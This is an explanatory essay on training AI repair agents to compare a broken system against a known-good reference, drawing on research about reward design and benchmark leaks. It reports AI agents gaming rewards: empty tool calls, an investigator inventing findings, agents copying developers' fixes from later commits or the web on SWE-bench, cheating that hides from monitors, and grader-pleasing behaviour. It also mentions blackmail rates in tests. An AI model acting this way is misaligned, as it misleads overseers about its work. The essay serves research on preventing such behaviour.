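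Let v be the share of runs with a valid reference and k the penalty for asking a question. An agent that checks for a reference first scores 1 − k(1 − v) on average, and one that asks immediately scores 1 − k, so checking first scores kv more. With v = 0.5, raising k from 0.1 to 0.4 increases this advantage from 0.05 to 0.2. However, k should not exceed 1, because an agent with no valid reference would then score more by leaving the service broken than by asking.

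The agent could also learn to recognise the versions instead of checking the address. If every misleading server has "test" in its name, the agent can succeed by avoiding that word. To prevent this, the designer would have to vary the names, dates and locations of the records, and the faults themselves. The task description can also reveal too much. Kim and colleagues kept the code and tests of one task fixed and changed only its description. Their model never succeeded when the description left out key definitions, and succeeded half the time when the description stated the required behaviour precisely. It succeeded every time when the description named the faulty part of the program and an input that made it fail. In the shop's environment, a description that mentioned the database address would leave the agent little to compare.

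### Rewarding the search

A more direct approach is to give the agent a bonus for each record it opens, but the agent can earn the bonus without learning anything from the records. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* when they told agents to make at least 50 tool calls, which are commands to other software. The target helped Claude models rely less on their own assumptions, but Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached it. Telling the Gemini and Grok models to use tools as much as possible worked better. The study used instructions rather than rewards, but rewarding the number of lookups would give an agent more reason to make empty ones.

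Rewarding the agent for what it finds causes a different problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how alarming its findings were or by whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. The investigator learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A repair agent rewarded for finding "the harmful change" might blame one of the shop's four changes when the cause was a rise in traffic.

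Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing to find, which made up half the training in their best version. After this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. A developer could adapt this to repairs by having a judge compare two searches for the cause of the same outage, and by including outages whose cause can't be found in any past state. The proposed judge would need access to the agent's commands to check whether the agent made the comparison it reported or invented it.

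Penalising fake lookups is risky because penalties for detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

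### Instructions and tools that require a comparison

Some of this behaviour may not need training. A tool could block the agent's first change until the agent has either named a reference and listed the differences from it, or reported that it found none. An agent could satisfy this rule by naming an arbitrary file, so the tool should run the comparison itself and attach the results of a test. It should not block emergency measures.

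Requiring reflection too often can do harm. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of making an agent reconsider its work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 58.6% |
| Reflect after every step | 56.0% |
| Review the finished attempt and redo it if it seems wrong | 58.2% |
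| Make two attempts and let a model choose one | 59.2% |
| Draw a plan from the first attempt, then start again with it | 61.8% |

The experiment did not test a known-good reference, because the plan came from the agent's own first attempt, which might have been wrong. It still suggests that a tool should require one comparison before the first change, rather than a pause at every step.

Tools can also make the comparison automatically. Gupta and colleagues' editing tool returns a list of the differences after each successful edit, so the agent can see at once if it has changed more than it intended. Shi and colleagues' HAFixAgent also gets its project history from a tool that runs automatically. Among Java bugs with traceable history, 99.5% led back to a single change. Only 58.4% of the Python bugs did, and for the others a language model had to pick the most relevant change. An automatic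 comparison is limited to the kinds of reference that the tool's designer thought of, while an agent that has learned to search might also think of asking the administrator of another shop.

### When finding the reference is cheating

On a benchmark, the same habit can look like cheating. SWE-bench gives an agent a copy of a project from just before its developers fixed a bug. Git, the program most projects use to record their history, stores each saved change as a commit, and the developers' fix is in a later commit. In 2025 people discovered that agents could read some of these later commits because the maintainers' code for hiding them missed some. The maintainers corrected the code and said that only more recent models seemed to have been affected.

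The same leak appeared in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that a multilingual version of SWE-bench still contained later commits for every language except Python, so agents could find the fix by searching for a number given in the task description. After those commits were removed, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar leak in SWE-Bench Pro had raised some models' measured success by up to 6.9%.

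Removing later commits doesn't stop an agent from finding the fix elsewhere. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 Max took the fix from later commits in 9% of runs but found it on the public web in 57%.

Outside a benchmark, looking for an existing fix is often sensible. If the shop's service fails because of a bug in somebody else's library, an engineer should check whether the library's developers have already released a fix. Looking for one during a benchmark is cheating, because the score is meant to measure whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

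I propose two conditions for telling a legitimate reference from a copied answer in such a test. The record must have existed when the system broke, and the agent must still have to work out which part of it applies. Monday's record meets both conditions, while the developers' later fix meets neither. A benchmark can enforce the first condition by deleting everything after the faulty version and keeping what came before, as Claw-SWE-Bench does.

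*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a stricter set-up that deletes the whole history, including every earlier working version, and leaves a single commit with the fault in it. The paper's example of a leak concerns bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug was a regression, meaning that something that used to work had stopped working. An agent with access to the full history searched for the original fix by its issue number and read it before editing anything. If that fix came after the faulty version, the agent copied the answer, but if it was an earlier repair that somebody had since undone, the agent did what a careful engineer would do. The paper notes that an older commit can contain the answer to a regression, and counts that as a leak too.

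Information from the answer can also reach an agent indirectly. Shi and colleagues' agent used only earlier changes, but the researchers had used the developers' fix to identify the faulty lines. This gave the agent a location to search before it read any history. Trials that shifted the location still gave it a strong hint.

The choice of history also affects what agents learn if developers train them on such tasks. With later commits available, training rewards a search for the answer. With no history at all, the agent has no occasion to look for a working version, and a penalty for every use of Git might teach it to avoid history in real repairs too. Keeping the earlier history and blocking both the later commits and the web would avoid all three problems. (These effects are inferences, and nobody in these studies trained agents under the different conditions to compare them.)

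### Whether the habit would generalise

An agent that has learned to check references in simulated web shops might not check them when it repairs a spreadsheet or a factory's control system. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases similar to those in a test can improve the test score without helping much in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

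Training examples that were less similar to the test worked better. In one set of conversations, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The equivalent for repairs would be conversations in which an engineer asks whether to trust an old backup and the model explains how to find out. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models improved faster when the training conversations included descriptions of tools, even though the tools were useless for the task. They concluded that varied training data is important for generalisation.

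What a model reads before it is trained on examples can also change what it learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A developer could therefore start with documents that explain why a working state is evidence and how it goes out of date, so that the agent is less likely to learn from the examples that it should always restore old settings.

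Other results are mixed. Rosu and Wang's investigator also worked with different software and on models whose hidden behaviours came from training instead of instructions, but it was still investigating language models. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on many other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. A habit may also fade with further training. Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that their model learned some behaviours in early rounds of training and lost them in later ones, although Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

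Variety may also strengthen reward-seeking, the unwanted habit of working out what the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Looking for a reference is such a strategy, but so is reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at first. Evidence from real models is less consistent. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in a similar test of the open model Olmo 3.

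An agent that seeks reward might check references only where it expects somebody to grade the check. A developer could test for this by giving the agent each repair twice, once after telling it that the score depends only on ending the timeouts. If the agent then stops checking whether Monday's database address is still right, it has learned to satisfy the grader rather than protect the customers' orders.
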